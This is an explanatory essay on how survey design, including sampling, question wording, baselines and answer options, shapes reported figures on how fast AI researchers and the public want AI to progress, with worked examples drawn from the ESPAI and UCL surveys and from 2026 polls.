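# How question design shapes what expert surveys report about the preferred pace of AI

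## How a survey turns researchers' opinions into a percentage

Several surveys have asked people who study or build artificial intelligence about their preferred pace, meaning how fast they want AI to progress, usually relative to its present speed. The results reach the public as percentages, and the share of researchers who seem to want a slowdown varies between surveys.

Two of the surveys are especially large. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a series that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the UCL survey, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London questioned more than 4,000 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. They published the first results in *Visions, values, voices* (2025). People soon use results like these in arguments about AI. Karanam, for example, used the UCL survey in *Are AI researchers concerned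 about the existential threat of AI?* to answer public warnings about the technology.

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking for the option to buy time. CBS News, in *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* (2026), described them as the people who best understand what AI can do. Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* that by September lab leaders were urging governments to impose restraint, while US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause because China would not join it.

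A survey figure can inform such a dispute only as far as it reflects respondents' opinions. It also reflects the instrument, which is the whole survey as respondents see it, including the invitation, question wording, question order and answer options. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the 2023 ESPAI invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. An invitation headed "the dangers of AI" would have made it a different instrument, even if the questions were identical.

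Survey researchers group the possible faults in a survey under the term "total survey error". *The total survey error framework*, a chapter in the textbook *Bit by Bit*, divides them into problems with who researchers talk to and problems with what they learn from those conversations.

### From all researchers to those who reply

Suppose a researcher, Ana, would like AI progress to go somewhat slower. For her opinion to count in the 2023 ESPAI, AI Impacts first needed her name. The survey's population of interest was all AI researchers, but no complete list of them exists. AI Impacts instead used a list of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at one of six leading venues for AI research (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The list from which a surveyor draws the people to invite is called the sampling frame. If Ana works at a company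 that does not publish its results, she is not on the list. Coverage error arises when the people missing from the list differ from those on it in what the survey measures (Pennay, 2014, *Introducing the Total Survey Error framework*).

Next the surveyor usually draws a random sample from the frame. This introduces sampling error, because the sample may by chance include a few too many people on one side. In 2022, AI Impacts wrote to a random half of the authors at two venues. In 2023 it wrote to everyone it could reach, but it put most questions to only a random subset of respondents, so the results for those questions were still subject to sampling error.

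The survey also missed people it couldn't reach. Grace and colleagues found email addresses for 20,066 of the names, but 1,607 of the addresses failed, which left 18,459. About 3,300 people, 15% of the list, never got the chance to decide whether to take part. Of the rest, 2,778 answered, so the response rate, the share of invited people who take the survey, was also 15%.

A survey with a low response rate can still be accurate if the people who reply hold similar opinions to those who don't. If their opinions differ, the survey has non-response bias. For example, if mainly the diners who disliked lunch fill in a canteen's comment cards, the cook will think the food is worse than it is. Pennay cites American research in which typical response rates for telephone polls fell from 36% in 1997 to 9% in 2012, yet the polls, after weighting, stayed accurate on most political, social and economic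 measures.

Weighting means counting some replies more than others. AI Impacts reports that women answered the 2023 ESPAI at about 66% of the overall rate, so a surveyor correcting for that would count each woman's reply about one and a half times. The correction reduces precision somewhat and can introduce error, called adjustment error in Pennay's scheme. It also requires information about the people who didn't reply, and a surveyor can often look up their sex but not their preferred pace.

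### From an opinion to a published figure

AI Impacts asked respondents which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them "feel most optimistic for humanity's future", with five answers from "much slower" to "much faster". A survey question has a validity problem when its wording measures a related idea instead of the intended one. For example, a respondent might feel most optimistic about humanity's future if global AI progress were slower, but still want faster progress in her own field.

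Measurement error enters between the question and the answer. It includes misreading and haste, which AI Impacts tried to reduce by having test respondents think aloud as they took the survey. It also includes whatever the form of the question does to the reply, often through features that look harmless:

- The baseline is the speed against which respondents judge "slower" and "faster". "Slower than last year" and "slower than the companies plan" can be very different requests.
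- An anchor is a number or reference point, in the question or before it, that pulls answers towards it. A buyer who first hears £500 for a used bicycle will tend to offer more than one who first hears £50.
- A middle option is an answer between the two sides, such as "current speed" in the ESPAI question. Some people choose it because they are content, others perhaps because they have no view.
- Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. The same person ticks "agree" for "AI should slow down" and, a page later, for "AI should speed up".
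- A framing effect is a change in answers that comes from the phrasing alone, while the thing in question stays the same. A patient may accept an operation that 90 in 100 people survive and refuse one that kills 10 in 100.

Analysts then process the answers, which can introduce processing error. Some ESPAI respondents typed a calendar year, such as 2033, instead of a number of years, so Grace and colleagues subtracted 2023. They recorded "never" as 100,000,000 years. These repairs are sensible, but they are still decisions. For the pace question, the main decision is which answers to combine. Adding the 4.8% who chose "much slower" to the 29.9% who chose "somewhat slower" gives 35% for "slower". Excluding the 26.9% who chose the current speed from the total raises that figure to 47%.

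Pennay's last entry is inferential error, where someone concludes more from a figure than the survey supports. For example, they might treat 35% of respondents as 35% of all AI researchers, or read the 35% as support for a particular law.

If every respondent answered the same questionnaire, the effect of its design would be very hard to detect. In a split-ballot experiment, the surveyor randomly gives respondents different versions of a question, so differences in the answers, beyond what chance would produce, are due to the version. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, describe a famous example from the Cold War. In one half of the sample, 37% of respondents were willing to let communist reporters into the United States. Interviewers first asked the other half whether American reporters should have access to Russia, which most people favoured, and 73%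 of that half were then willing to let the communist reporters in.

### What the margin of error covers

News reports often print a single number about error beside a poll, the margin of error. It deals with sampling error alone. For a percentage, the usual formula is

margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the percentage written as a fraction and n is the number of respondents. The square root gives the typical distance between the result of one random sample and the true figure, and multiplying by 1.96 widens the range enough to take in 95% of samples. For 35% of 1,000 respondents:

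1.96 × √( 0.35 × 0.65 / 1,000 ) = 1.96 × 0.0151 = 0.0296

The margin of error is about 3 percentage points, which gives a range from 32% to 38%. If a surveyor drew many such samples and calculated a range from each, about 95 in 100 of those ranges would contain the true figure. The margin is widest when the result is 50%, and it shrinks slowly as the sample grows. Going from 1,000 respondents to 2,000 reduces it by only about one point, according to the American Association for Public Opinion Research's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023). For a subgroup of 200, the margin is 6.9 points.

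The margin-of-error formula assumes that everyone in the population had a known, nonzero chance of being selected, so AAPOR restricts it to random samples. AI Impacts wrote to every author it could reach, and 2,778 chose to reply. Computing a margin of error from these ESPAI replies means treating volunteers as a random sample.

The margin-of-error formula leaves out errors from non-response, coverage and mismeasurement, which Pew Research Center (2020) considers as important as sampling error. Election polls give some idea of the size of these errors, because they can be compared with the actual results. Pew put the average error of a poll estimate closer to 6 points than to the 3 implied by a typical margin. Morris, in *Polling Uncertainty, Explained*, compared 10,443 American election polls from 1998 to 2025 with the certified results and found that about 23% missed by more than the theoretical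 margin, compared with the 5% expected from sampling error alone. There will never be a count of how many AI researchers want a slower pace, so nobody can say whether doubling the margin would be enough for surveys of them.

Surveying more people doesn't reduce an error that pushes every answer in the same direction. Bit by Bit calls this systematic error bias, and calls random error variance. Suppose the true figure is 35% and a question's wording adds 8 points. With 1,000 respondents, the survey gives about 43%, plus or minus 3 points. With 10,000, the margin shrinks to plus or minus 1 point, but the estimate is still about 8 points too high.

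Statisticians combine the two kinds of error as the mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance. For the smaller survey that is 8² + 1.57², or 64 + 2.5. The wording accounts for 96% of the total, and the printed margin describes the other 4%. Groves and Lyberg (2010) note in *Total survey error* that estimating the separate components places heavy demands on a survey's design, and that most surveys do not attempt it.

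### Whether the opinion exists before the question

This arithmetic assumes that there is a true figure, and so that Ana had a preferred pace in mind before anyone asked. Zaller and Feldman write that most opinion research rests on this view, in which people store attitudes in memory and retrieve them when an interviewer asks. Its defenders know that the same person's answers can vary, but they attribute this to vague language, which makes it hard to match an attitude to the words offered. Random variation of this sort largely cancels out across a sample.

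Zaller and Feldman propose that people mostly form their answers on the spot. They suggest that most people hold reasons on both sides of most issues and average whichever come to mind, and that recently considered reasons come to mind more easily. They draw on the psychologists Roger Tourangeau and Kenneth Rasinski, who divide answering into four steps. Respondents decide what the issue is, search their minds for relevant thoughts, combine them into a judgement, and fit it to the available answers. The questionnaire can interfere with any of these steps.

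People often contradict themselves when asked the same survey question twice. Interviewers asked the same Americans the same two policy questions in January and June 1980, and only 45% to 55% gave the same answer both times, though about 30% could have done so by chance. In a 1987 study, one teacher demanded more government spending because of a crisis in education, and a month later wanted spending cut because government was too big. The teacher showed no sign of conflict in either interview. In *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1987) found that about two-thirds of respondents in that study gave at least one reason for each side of an issue over the two interviews.

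A simple model shows how this affects a percentage. Suppose 35% of the reasons each respondent could think of favour a slower pace, and everyone answers from the first reason that comes to mind. Each person would then give the same answer on two occasions only about 55% of the time (0.35² + 0.65²). Surveys of a thousand such people would still each report roughly 35%, so a stable percentage doesn't prove that opinions are settled. If a question about AI accidents just before the one on pace made reasons for slowing come to mind first 45% of the time, the figure would rise by 10 points even though nobody had learned or decided anything.

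If people have stored opinions, rewording a question without changing the issue should leave the percentage the same, apart from chance. If people build answers as they go, rewording should shift the percentage in a predictable direction, most of all among people with mixed reasons. Zaller and Feldman cite experiments by Tourangeau and colleagues that fit the second prediction. Earlier questions moved answers only among people who had mixed feelings about an issue they thought very important. Those answers moved by 19 points on average, from 4 points on abortion to 36 on defence spending.

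The case against stored opinions is good but not conclusive. Someone who believes in stored opinions can say that asking about American reporters first turned the next question into one about equal treatment, on which people already had firm views. Zaller and Feldman also predicted that making people stop and think before answering would make their answers steadier from one interview to the next. It did not, although a difference between the two questionnaires makes that result harder to interpret. Another possibility is that people keep an overall judgment, update it as news arrives, and forget the reasons for it. In 1992 Zaller and Feldman knew of no evidence for this on policy questions, but they expected the theory to eventually include some version of it.

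AI experts can train models for years without ever having to decide how fast AI should advance worldwide, so they may not have a stored opinion on it. They do have more reasons to draw on than most people, which by Zaller and Feldman's account should make their answers steadier. In the 2023 ESPAI, about 40% of respondents said they had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, a subject close to the question of pace. AI Impacts records that the survey explained "a lot" as "I have thought enough to have my own views on the topic", so most respondents did not claim even that much, and only 10.3% called the subject a particular interest. Many also had reasons on both sides, since 64% gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes from machines that outperform people at every task. Someone can see both possibilities and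 still firmly want AI to slow down, but question wording can influence answers when people have such mixed views.

In split-ballot tests on the same researchers, question wording changed the answers in one case but not detectably in another. Grace and colleagues asked half of them for the year by which such machines would have a given chance of being feasible, and the other half for the chance by a given year. The first group's answers put even odds 17 years away, and the second group's put them 34 years away. When Grace and colleagues added work on biased models to the examples of AI safety research, respondents' views on how far society should prioritise that research did not detectably change. Neither test settles how much wording affects preferences, because the first concerned a forecast and the second, though it concerned a preference, only added one example to a list.

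## What AI researchers have been asked about pace, and what they answered

Grace and colleagues tested alternative wordings of several questions but describe only one wording of their question about preferred pace. To see how researchers respond to a different pace question, readers therefore have to compare separate surveys, which differ in much more than wording.

### The 2023 ESPAI

AI Impacts asked respondents to its 2023 survey which rate of global AI progress would make them most optimistic, and told them to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. It sent most of the invitations on 15 October and closed the survey on 24 October. It offered each participant $50 or an equivalent donation to charity, because payment had clearly raised the response rate in a pilot.

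Of those who chose one of the five speeds, 4.8% picked "much slower", 29.9% "somewhat slower", 26.9% "current speed", 22.8% "somewhat faster" and 15.6% "much faster". Grace and colleagues excluded the 29 people who answered "other" from these percentages. Slightly more people preferred faster progress (38.4%) than slower progress (34.7%). The difference was larger at the extremes, where more than three times as many people chose "much faster" as "much slower". The median answer was "current speed".

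The journal version of the paper rounds each figure to a whole number, so the figures for faster progress add up to 39% and all the figures together add up to 101%.

Grace and colleagues print no number of respondents beside these results. The number matters because it varied widely between questions. About 650 people answered some of the questions on AI's future, while 2,704 answered the one on the long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task. For the gap between two answers to the same question, the margin of error is

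margin = 1.96 × √( (p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²) / n )

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, here 0.384 and 0.347. With 650 respondents the margin is 6.6 points, and with 2,704 it is 3.2 points. The lead for faster progress is 3.7 points, so even if the respondents were a random sample, it would take about 2,050 of them to put the lead beyond the usual range of chance. With 650 respondents, the lead would amount to 24 people, fewer than the 29 who answered "other".

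Grace and colleagues also changed the meaning of the result slightly when they summarised it. Respondents chose the speed that would make them feel most optimistic, but the results section calls this the speed they "would prefer". The abstract of the January 2024 preprint reports disagreement about whether faster or slower progress "would be better for the future of humanity". Many respondents may have treated these as the same question, but someone could find slower progress reassuring and still doubt that it would lead to a better future. The abstract of the 2025 journal version omits the pace result but keeps the finding that researchers broadly agreed on giving more priority to research on reducing AI's risks.

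Researchers can support more safety research without wanting AI progress to slow down. In the 2023 ESPAI, 70% of respondents wanted society to prioritize safety research more than it did. If 70% of researchers want this and 35% want slower progress, at least 35% want more safety research but not slower progress.

Grace and colleagues also asked respondents whether progress in their own area had been faster in the first or second half of their time working in it. In 2023, 60% said the second half and 17% said the first. Some of the people who chose "current speed" may therefore have been endorsing a pace they already thought was quick.

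### How the press could read the 2023 answers

VentureBeat reported that many people working in AI were surprised and "increasingly concerned" by its rapid progress. The answers about pace give this story some support, since about a third of respondents wanted AI to go slower. But even more wanted it to speed up, so a reporter could have used the same answers to write the opposite story. Either story would report its numbers accurately but leave out the 27% who chose the current speed.

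The word "increasingly" is harder to defend. In the 2022 ESPAI, 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, from machines that outperform people at every task. In 2023, 38% did, and the average probability fell from 14% to 9%. The share who wanted more priority for safety research rose slightly, from 68% to 70%. Grace and colleagues report no earlier answers to the pace question, so their survey can't show whether support for slowing had grown.

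Between the two surveys, the year by which respondents gave even odds that such machines would be feasible moved from 2060 to 2047. This could explain why VentureBeat wrote about surprise, but people can expect faster progress and be pleased about it.

### The UCL survey

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report the UCL survey. They collected the names of 165,226 people who had written AI papers posted on arXiv, a website for sharing research papers, between January 2020 and February 2024, and emailed a random 99,516 of them. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and respondents were not paid. The team analysed 4,260 responses, 77% of them from people who worked in universities or research organisations.

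On pace, respondents said how far they agreed or disagreed with the statement "AI should be developed as quickly as possible". About four in ten disagreed and 29% agreed. Assuming nearly everyone answered, roughly three in ten took neither side.

Someone who wants AI development to stop would disagree with this statement, but so might someone who wants it to go somewhat faster than now, as long as companies leave time for testing. In the 2023 ESPAI, 84% of respondents chose a speed below "much faster", and any of them could consistently have rejected "as quickly as possible". The share who rejected the statement, four in ten, is therefore a poor estimate of how many researchers want AI to slow down.

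The figure for support is also hard to compare with the ESPAI. Taken literally, "as quickly as possible" is a stronger demand than "much faster", but 29% supported it, nearly twice the 15.6% who chose "much faster" in the ESPAI. The UCL respondents may have been more in favor of speed. They may also have read the phrase loosely, as "without needless delay", or the agree–disagree format may have led some additional respondents to agree. The two results alone can't show which explanation is right.

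Some respondents were optimistic about AI but did not support developing it as quickly as possible. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% of respondents thought AI had more benefits than risks, while 9% thought the opposite. Even if everyone who supported maximum speed was in that 54%, that would leave 25% of all respondents who saw more benefits than risks but did not support it.

Fifty-one percent of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can match or beat people at most tasks, is inevitable. O'Donovan and colleagues found that these respondents were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Perhaps delay seems pointless to people who think AGI is certain. People enthusiastic about AI may also be quicker to believe that AGI is coming. The survey did not define AGI and, as Tech Brew noted, the question had no time limit,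 so a researcher expecting AGI in five years and one expecting it in two hundred could both agree.

O'Donovan and colleagues also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and respondents answered in their own words. The team sorted 3,718 replies into categories, assigning up to three to each reply. Rapid development was a worry in 1.6% of replies (about 60), and the opposite worry, that progress might stall or pause, appeared in 1.0% (about 37). Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%.

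These small figures are compatible with wide support for a slowdown, because a researcher who worries most about malicious use might want slower progress for that reason. But they suggest that few researchers think of speed first when they think about what could go wrong. If Zaller and Feldman are right that people form many of their answers on the spot, question wording could affect what researchers say about pace.

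Another survey comes close to asking about pace. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. Of the respondents, 77% prioritized designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly, and 23% chose AGI. People who want a slowdown would probably choose the first answer, but so would people who want useful, low-risk systems as soon as possible.

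### The 2024 ESPAI and the November 2026 survey

AI Impacts has published the 2024 results of its survey series as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The summary describes respondents' "expectations about the pace of AI progress", which are forecasts, and gives no figure for the pace they wanted. If AI Impacts repeated its 2023 pace question word for word, the answers would allow a much better comparison than any of the others here, because new wording could not explain a change in the percentages. A change could still come from chance or from a different mix of respondents.

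The most recent figure is the hardest to interpret. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (the most capable models). According to Sandle's summary, the survey suggests that unease about the pace of AI is "no longer confined" to a small group of safety campaigners. But 35% of ESPAI respondents already preferred a slower speed in October 2023, so the unease extended beyond campaigners then too.

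The summary gives no sponsor, fieldwork dates, sample size, response rate, question wording or list of answers. Without that list, it is hard to know what "more than half" includes. The description would be accurate if 45% wanted to slow frontier AI and 8% wanted to stop it, or if 15% wanted to slow it and 38% wanted to stop it, but a government would probably respond to those two results very differently. The ESPAI did not include stopping as an answer, so anyone who wanted that had to choose "much slower" or "other".

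The missing details also make it hard to say how far opinion has moved. Compared with the 35% in the 2023 ESPAI, "more than half" looks like a rise of at least 15 points. But the 2023 figure becomes 47% if people who chose the current speed are excluded, so if the new survey had no such middle option, the rise could be as small as three or four points. A real shift is plausible after three years of rapid progress, and the July 2026 letter from employees of AI companies also suggests one. But because the signatories chose to sign, the letter can't show how large the shift is among researchers in general.

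| Survey | Who answered | Question about pace | Answers on offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, October 2023 | Authors at six leading AI venues; 2,778 in the whole survey, with no number beside this result | The rate of global AI progress over five years that would make them most optimistic for humanity | Five speeds and "other" | Either "slower" answer 34.7%; current speed 26.9%; either "faster" answer 38.4% |
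| UCL survey, June–July 2024 | Authors of AI papers on arXiv; 4,260 in the analysis | "AI should be developed as quickly as possible" | Agree–disagree scale | In favour 29%; against about 40%; neither roughly 30% |
| UCL survey, open question | 3,718 replies | The one thing that most worries them about AI | Their own words | Rapid development 1.6%; slowing progress 1.0% |
| ESPAI, 2024 | 1,580 authors at leading AI venues | Summary mentions expected pace only | Not in summary | No figure for preferred pace in summary |
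| Survey reported by Sandle, November 2026 | AI researchers; number not in summary | Wording not in summary | Not in summary | More than half for slowing or stopping frontier AI |

Read from top to bottom, the table might seem to show support for slowing AI rising from 35% to 40% and then to more than half. Several differences between the surveys rule out that reading:

- **Year:** The ESPAI respondents compared their preferred speed with the speed of progress in October 2023. "Slowing" in November 2026 would presumably mean slowing from the speed of 2026, so a researcher who still wanted the 2023 speed could have moved from "current speed" to "slower" without changing their mind.
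- **People:** AI Impacts invited people who had published at six selective venues in a single year. The UCL team invited authors from four years of arXiv papers, including social scientists who study AI and researchers who apply it in other fields.
- **Wording:** The ESPAI question was about hope for humanity and covered AI progress worldwide. The UCL statement was about how AI should be developed, and the November 2026 result concerned only frontier AI.
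- **Answers on offer:** ESPAI respondents could choose a slower speed directly. UCL respondents could only reject the fastest one, and the November 2026 figure includes people who wanted development to stop.
- **Organisers and payment:** AI Impacts paid its respondents, and its funding came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The UCL team paid nothing and had funding from UK Research and Innovation, a public body. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the ESPAI as the work of an organisation focused on existential risk, although the invitation did not mention risk.

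## What "slower" means: baseline, actor, scope and purpose

Two researchers can both answer "somewhat slower" to the same question and want different things. One might want the biggest companies to train new models less often, while the other might not object to the research but want schools and hospitals to wait before using the results. "Slower" is a definite request only when someone specifies which activity should slow down, compared with what, by how much, who should do it, whether their rivals will too, for how long, and for whose benefit. If a survey leaves out any of these details, respondents have to fill them in themselves, and they may do so differently.

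The table below shows the baseline, actor, scope and purpose for the ESPAI and UCL questions. For comparison, it includes an actual proposal, the "pause letter" that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published in March 2023. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) notes how precise the letter's demands were.

| Part | ESPAI, 2023 | UCL survey, 2024 | Pause letter, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
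| Activity | "Global AI progress", which could mean research, training or use | AI being "developed", which may or may not include use | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
| Baseline | "Current speed", with no definition | None | The capability of GPT-4 |
| Amount | "Somewhat" or "much" | The maximum possible | A complete stop |
| Actor | Open | Open | AI labs |
| Rivals | Any change affects all projects equally | Open | All labs stop together |
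| Duration | The next five years | Open | Six months |
| Purpose | Optimism for humanity's future | Open | Time to understand the systems and make them safer |

The UCL statement leaves respondents to interpret almost everything, including which country is developing AI. O'Donovan and colleagues had respondents in 92 countries, with 25% working in the United States, 11% in the UK and 8% in China. Even those who pictured their own country developing AI as quickly as possible therefore had different countries in mind.

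### Which activity slows down

Many researchers worry more about how people use AI than about how fast it improves. Nearly a quarter of replies to the UCL survey's open question mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Someone with that worry might want companies to release systems more slowly while research continues at the same pace. In Struckman and Kupiec's interviews, for example, the computer scientist Benjamin Rosman said the largest models did not need to be open to the public.

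The speed of AI development is easy to confuse with the speed of its use, even when respondents answer in their own words. O'Donovan and colleagues define their "speed" category as worry about the rapid development of larger and larger models, but their example reply complains that industry is "adapting AI in almost everything", which is about use.

Slowing one activity may also do little to slow AI as a whole. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a treaty that would cap the computing power used to train a model. Even a cap below the amount that companies commonly use would not pause AI development, because training data and algorithms would keep improving. A researcher could therefore support the cap and still expect, or even want, fairly quick progress.

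### When the baseline moves

The missing baseline matters most when people compare surveys from different years. Suppose Ben, a researcher, wants AI to advance by one unit a year. In 2023 it advances by one unit, and he answers "current speed". In 2026 it advances by two units, so he answers "slower", even though the pace he wants hasn't changed.

A whole survey's results could shift in the same way. Suppose that in the 2023 ESPAI, everyone who chose "somewhat faster" wanted 1.5 units a year and everyone who chose "much faster" wanted three. If the actual speed then doubled from one unit to two, everyone except the 15.6% who wanted three units would prefer a slower speed, so support for slowing would rise from 35% to 84% even though no one's preferred speed had changed.

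Probably only some people think like Ben. Others may want AI to go a little slower or faster than it happens to be going, and they would give the same answer in both years. In this example, the people whose answers could change are the 49.7% who chose "current speed" or "somewhat faster" in 2023. If a fraction f of them have a fixed speed in mind and the rest repeat their old answers, then

share answering "slower" = 34.7% + f × 49.7%

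The result passes 50% once f is above 0.31. So if AI progress had doubled in speed and about a third of this group had fixed preferences, that would be enough to turn the 2023 answers into the "more than half" that Sandle reported in November 2026.

The doubling is hypothetical, and the November survey may have asked a very different question. But a large increase since 2023 is plausible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. If he is right, even surveys from the spring and autumn of that year may have different baselines.

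A moving baseline can raise support for acceleration too. If progress had halved after 2023, Ben would now answer "faster". If, like Ben, everyone who chose "current speed" still wanted the 2023 speed, support for faster progress would rise from 38% to at least 65%.

A surveyor could name a fixed baseline, such as the speed of progress in 2023, and use it every year. Respondents would then have to remember how fast progress was that year, which would introduce new errors. Asking them to compare with both today and a named year would at least show how many people think like Ben.

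"Current speed" is also ambiguous when progress is accelerating. It could mean holding progress at this year's rate or letting it keep accelerating on its present course. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used another baseline. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Altman expected progress to remain rapid but thought it "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Amodei also wanted to slow the improvement of AI models, and added that "Progress will still seem fast".

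Suppose AI advances by one unit this year. Under the companies' existing plans, it would speed up to three units a year, and with the safety measures Altman has in mind, it would speed up to two. Someone who thinks two units a year would be best should answer "faster" to the ESPAI question if they take "current speed" to mean this year's rate. If a pollster used Altman's phrase instead, the same person should say they want AI to be slower. A newspaper could accurately report this person as wanting either faster or slower AI.

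### Assuming that everyone slows down

The ESPAI specifies that any change in speed affects all projects equally. Without this clause, some respondents would picture a worldwide agreement and others a single company falling behind its competitors, and the published percentage would combine answers to these two scenarios. The clause also removes the worry that slowing down would give a rival the lead.

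But that worry is a large part of the real dispute. A researcher might most want everyone to slow down, next prefer that nobody did, and least want her own country to slow down alone. She would answer "slower" in the ESPAI but oppose a law that slowed only her own country's companies. All of the 35% who chose a slower speed could have this ranking, so we can't tell from that figure how many researchers would support a slowdown by one company or one country.

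Four company leaders took a similar position on a single Saturday in September 2026, when Amodei, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as American companies led China's, because beyond that point Chinese projects would pull ahead. Finke puts the American lead at about seven months. By Amodei's rule, a slowdown without China could set American companies back by about seven months at most, however dangerous the technology seemed.

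Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, point out that the leading companies could in theory slow down whenever they liked, but that their proposals depend on cooperation and, to some extent, on regulation. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, it would show that they really wanted to get favourable regulation or influence the election. But refusing wouldn't show that, because a company that sincerely wanted everyone to slow down, but feared doing so alone, would also refuse.

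The clause also affects support for faster progress. Someone may want their own country to speed up to win a race. If every project speeds up equally, the country gains no lead, so this person might choose "current speed". The 38% figure for faster global progress could therefore understate support for national acceleration. It could also overstate that support if some of these respondents want faster progress for everyone but dislike races between countries.

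The clause also leaves no room for changing the mix of AI projects. In the UCL survey, researchers clearly favored government funding of AI in healthcare and education, and were much less enthusiastic about military AI. Someone who wants medical AI to speed up and military AI to slow down can't say so if both must change equally. In the ESPAI, they could choose "other", but they might instead choose "current speed" and be indistinguishable from people who were content with things as they were.

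A surveyor can ask about rivals directly instead of telling respondents to ignore them. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a pledge for employees of the world's leading AI companies. Signatories would stop work on advancing AI models for at least K months, but only if at least N employees of each company signed. The proposal begins with a survey to find out which version, if any, employees would accept. One of its open questions is whether Western employees would still take part if the pledge left out Chinese companies. A survey that varied N, K and the list of companies could show how far support for slowing down depends on what rivals do.

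### Too fast, the best speed, and a policy

Someone can think the traffic on their street is too fast, consider 20 miles an hour ideal, and oppose speed bumps. Surveys about AI can similarly ask for an evaluation (whether AI is moving too fast), a preference (which speed would be best) or a policy choice (whether respondents would support a particular policy). A person's answer to one of these questions does not settle their answers to the others.

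In September 2026, the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research asked 2,140 US adults to evaluate the pace of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI technology in the US was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Another 27% thought the speed was about right, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Among Democrats, 76% said it was too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans. A February 2026 survey gave a similar result, with 63% answering "too quickly" and 2% "too slowly" (Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*).

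Agreement this broad is informative, but people who answer "too fast" don't specify what AI is too fast for. They may mean that AI is advancing faster than the law can adapt, or that workers can't retrain quickly enough. Slower AI would help in both cases, but so might quicker lawmaking or better training. Also, someone who thinks AI is much too fast counts the same as someone who thinks it is slightly too fast.

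People who find AI too fast can also want the government to do things that might speed it up. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% of adults found AI too fast, and about half thought it extremely or very important for the government to promote technological innovation. Because these shares add up to about 114%, at least about 14% of adults must have given both answers.

The public in AP-NORC's survey was evaluating AI in the United States in 2026, while the researchers in the ESPAI were choosing a speed for the whole world in 2023. Comparing AP-NORC's 64% with the ESPAI's 35% therefore doesn't show that the public is nearly twice as keen as researchers to slow AI down. A researcher who chose "current speed" in 2023 might well answer "too fast" now.

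Support also varies with the policy. In a Future of Life Institute (2025) poll of US adults, nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers had proved it safe. More than a third of respondents must have supported both. They may have wanted a pause followed by slow development, or they may have approved of anything that sounded cautious. The institute would have had to make them choose between the two policies to find out which they preferred.

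Some policy questions include a trade-off. According to King's College London, 66% of the UK public backed close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development and innovation. This is good evidence that people would accept slower progress in exchange for regulation, at least when answering a survey. It doesn't mean they want slower progress for its own sake, and many would presumably welcome the regulation without the delay.

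### From "slower" to a slowdown policy

People who cite surveys of researchers often want to draw a conclusion about policy. The simplest version of the argument is that 35% of the researchers surveyed prefer slower progress, so 35% of them support a slowdown policy. For this to work, all of the following would need to be true:

1. Everyone who chose a slower speed wants AI to go slower.
2. They would still want this if some projects carried on at full speed.
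3. They believe that a policy could slow AI down.
4. They accept the scope, length and costs of the particular policy.
5. Nobody who chose another answer supports it.

The safest claim is that people who chose "slower" want AI to slow down, although the ESPAI asked about optimism for humanity, not what respondents wanted overall.

Support for slowing down would probably fall if some projects carried on at full speed, but the ESPAI clause makes it impossible to say by how much. Amodei's limit shows that even a prominent supporter would withdraw support if China continued and the delay grew too long.

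Struckman and Kupiec's interviews suggest that people can want slower AI progress without expecting a policy to deliver it. As students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), they emailed 143 early signatories of the pause letter to ask why they had signed. They received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 signatories. Every signatory they heard from thought the unchecked speed of AI development was wrong for the time. But almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and more than a few considered it unrealistic or not the right step. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, didn't believe anyone who signed expected a pause. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist, thought one was unlikely, partly because companies didn't trust each other to stop.

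A person can support a policy while thinking it is unlikely to happen. Struckman and Kupiec allowed for this by asking people to rate separately whether a moratorium was necessary and whether it would happen. But some signatories objected to the proposal itself. The AI researcher Ricardo Baeza-Yates thought the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons, and the computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". They signed largely to get the attention of developers, regulators and the public.

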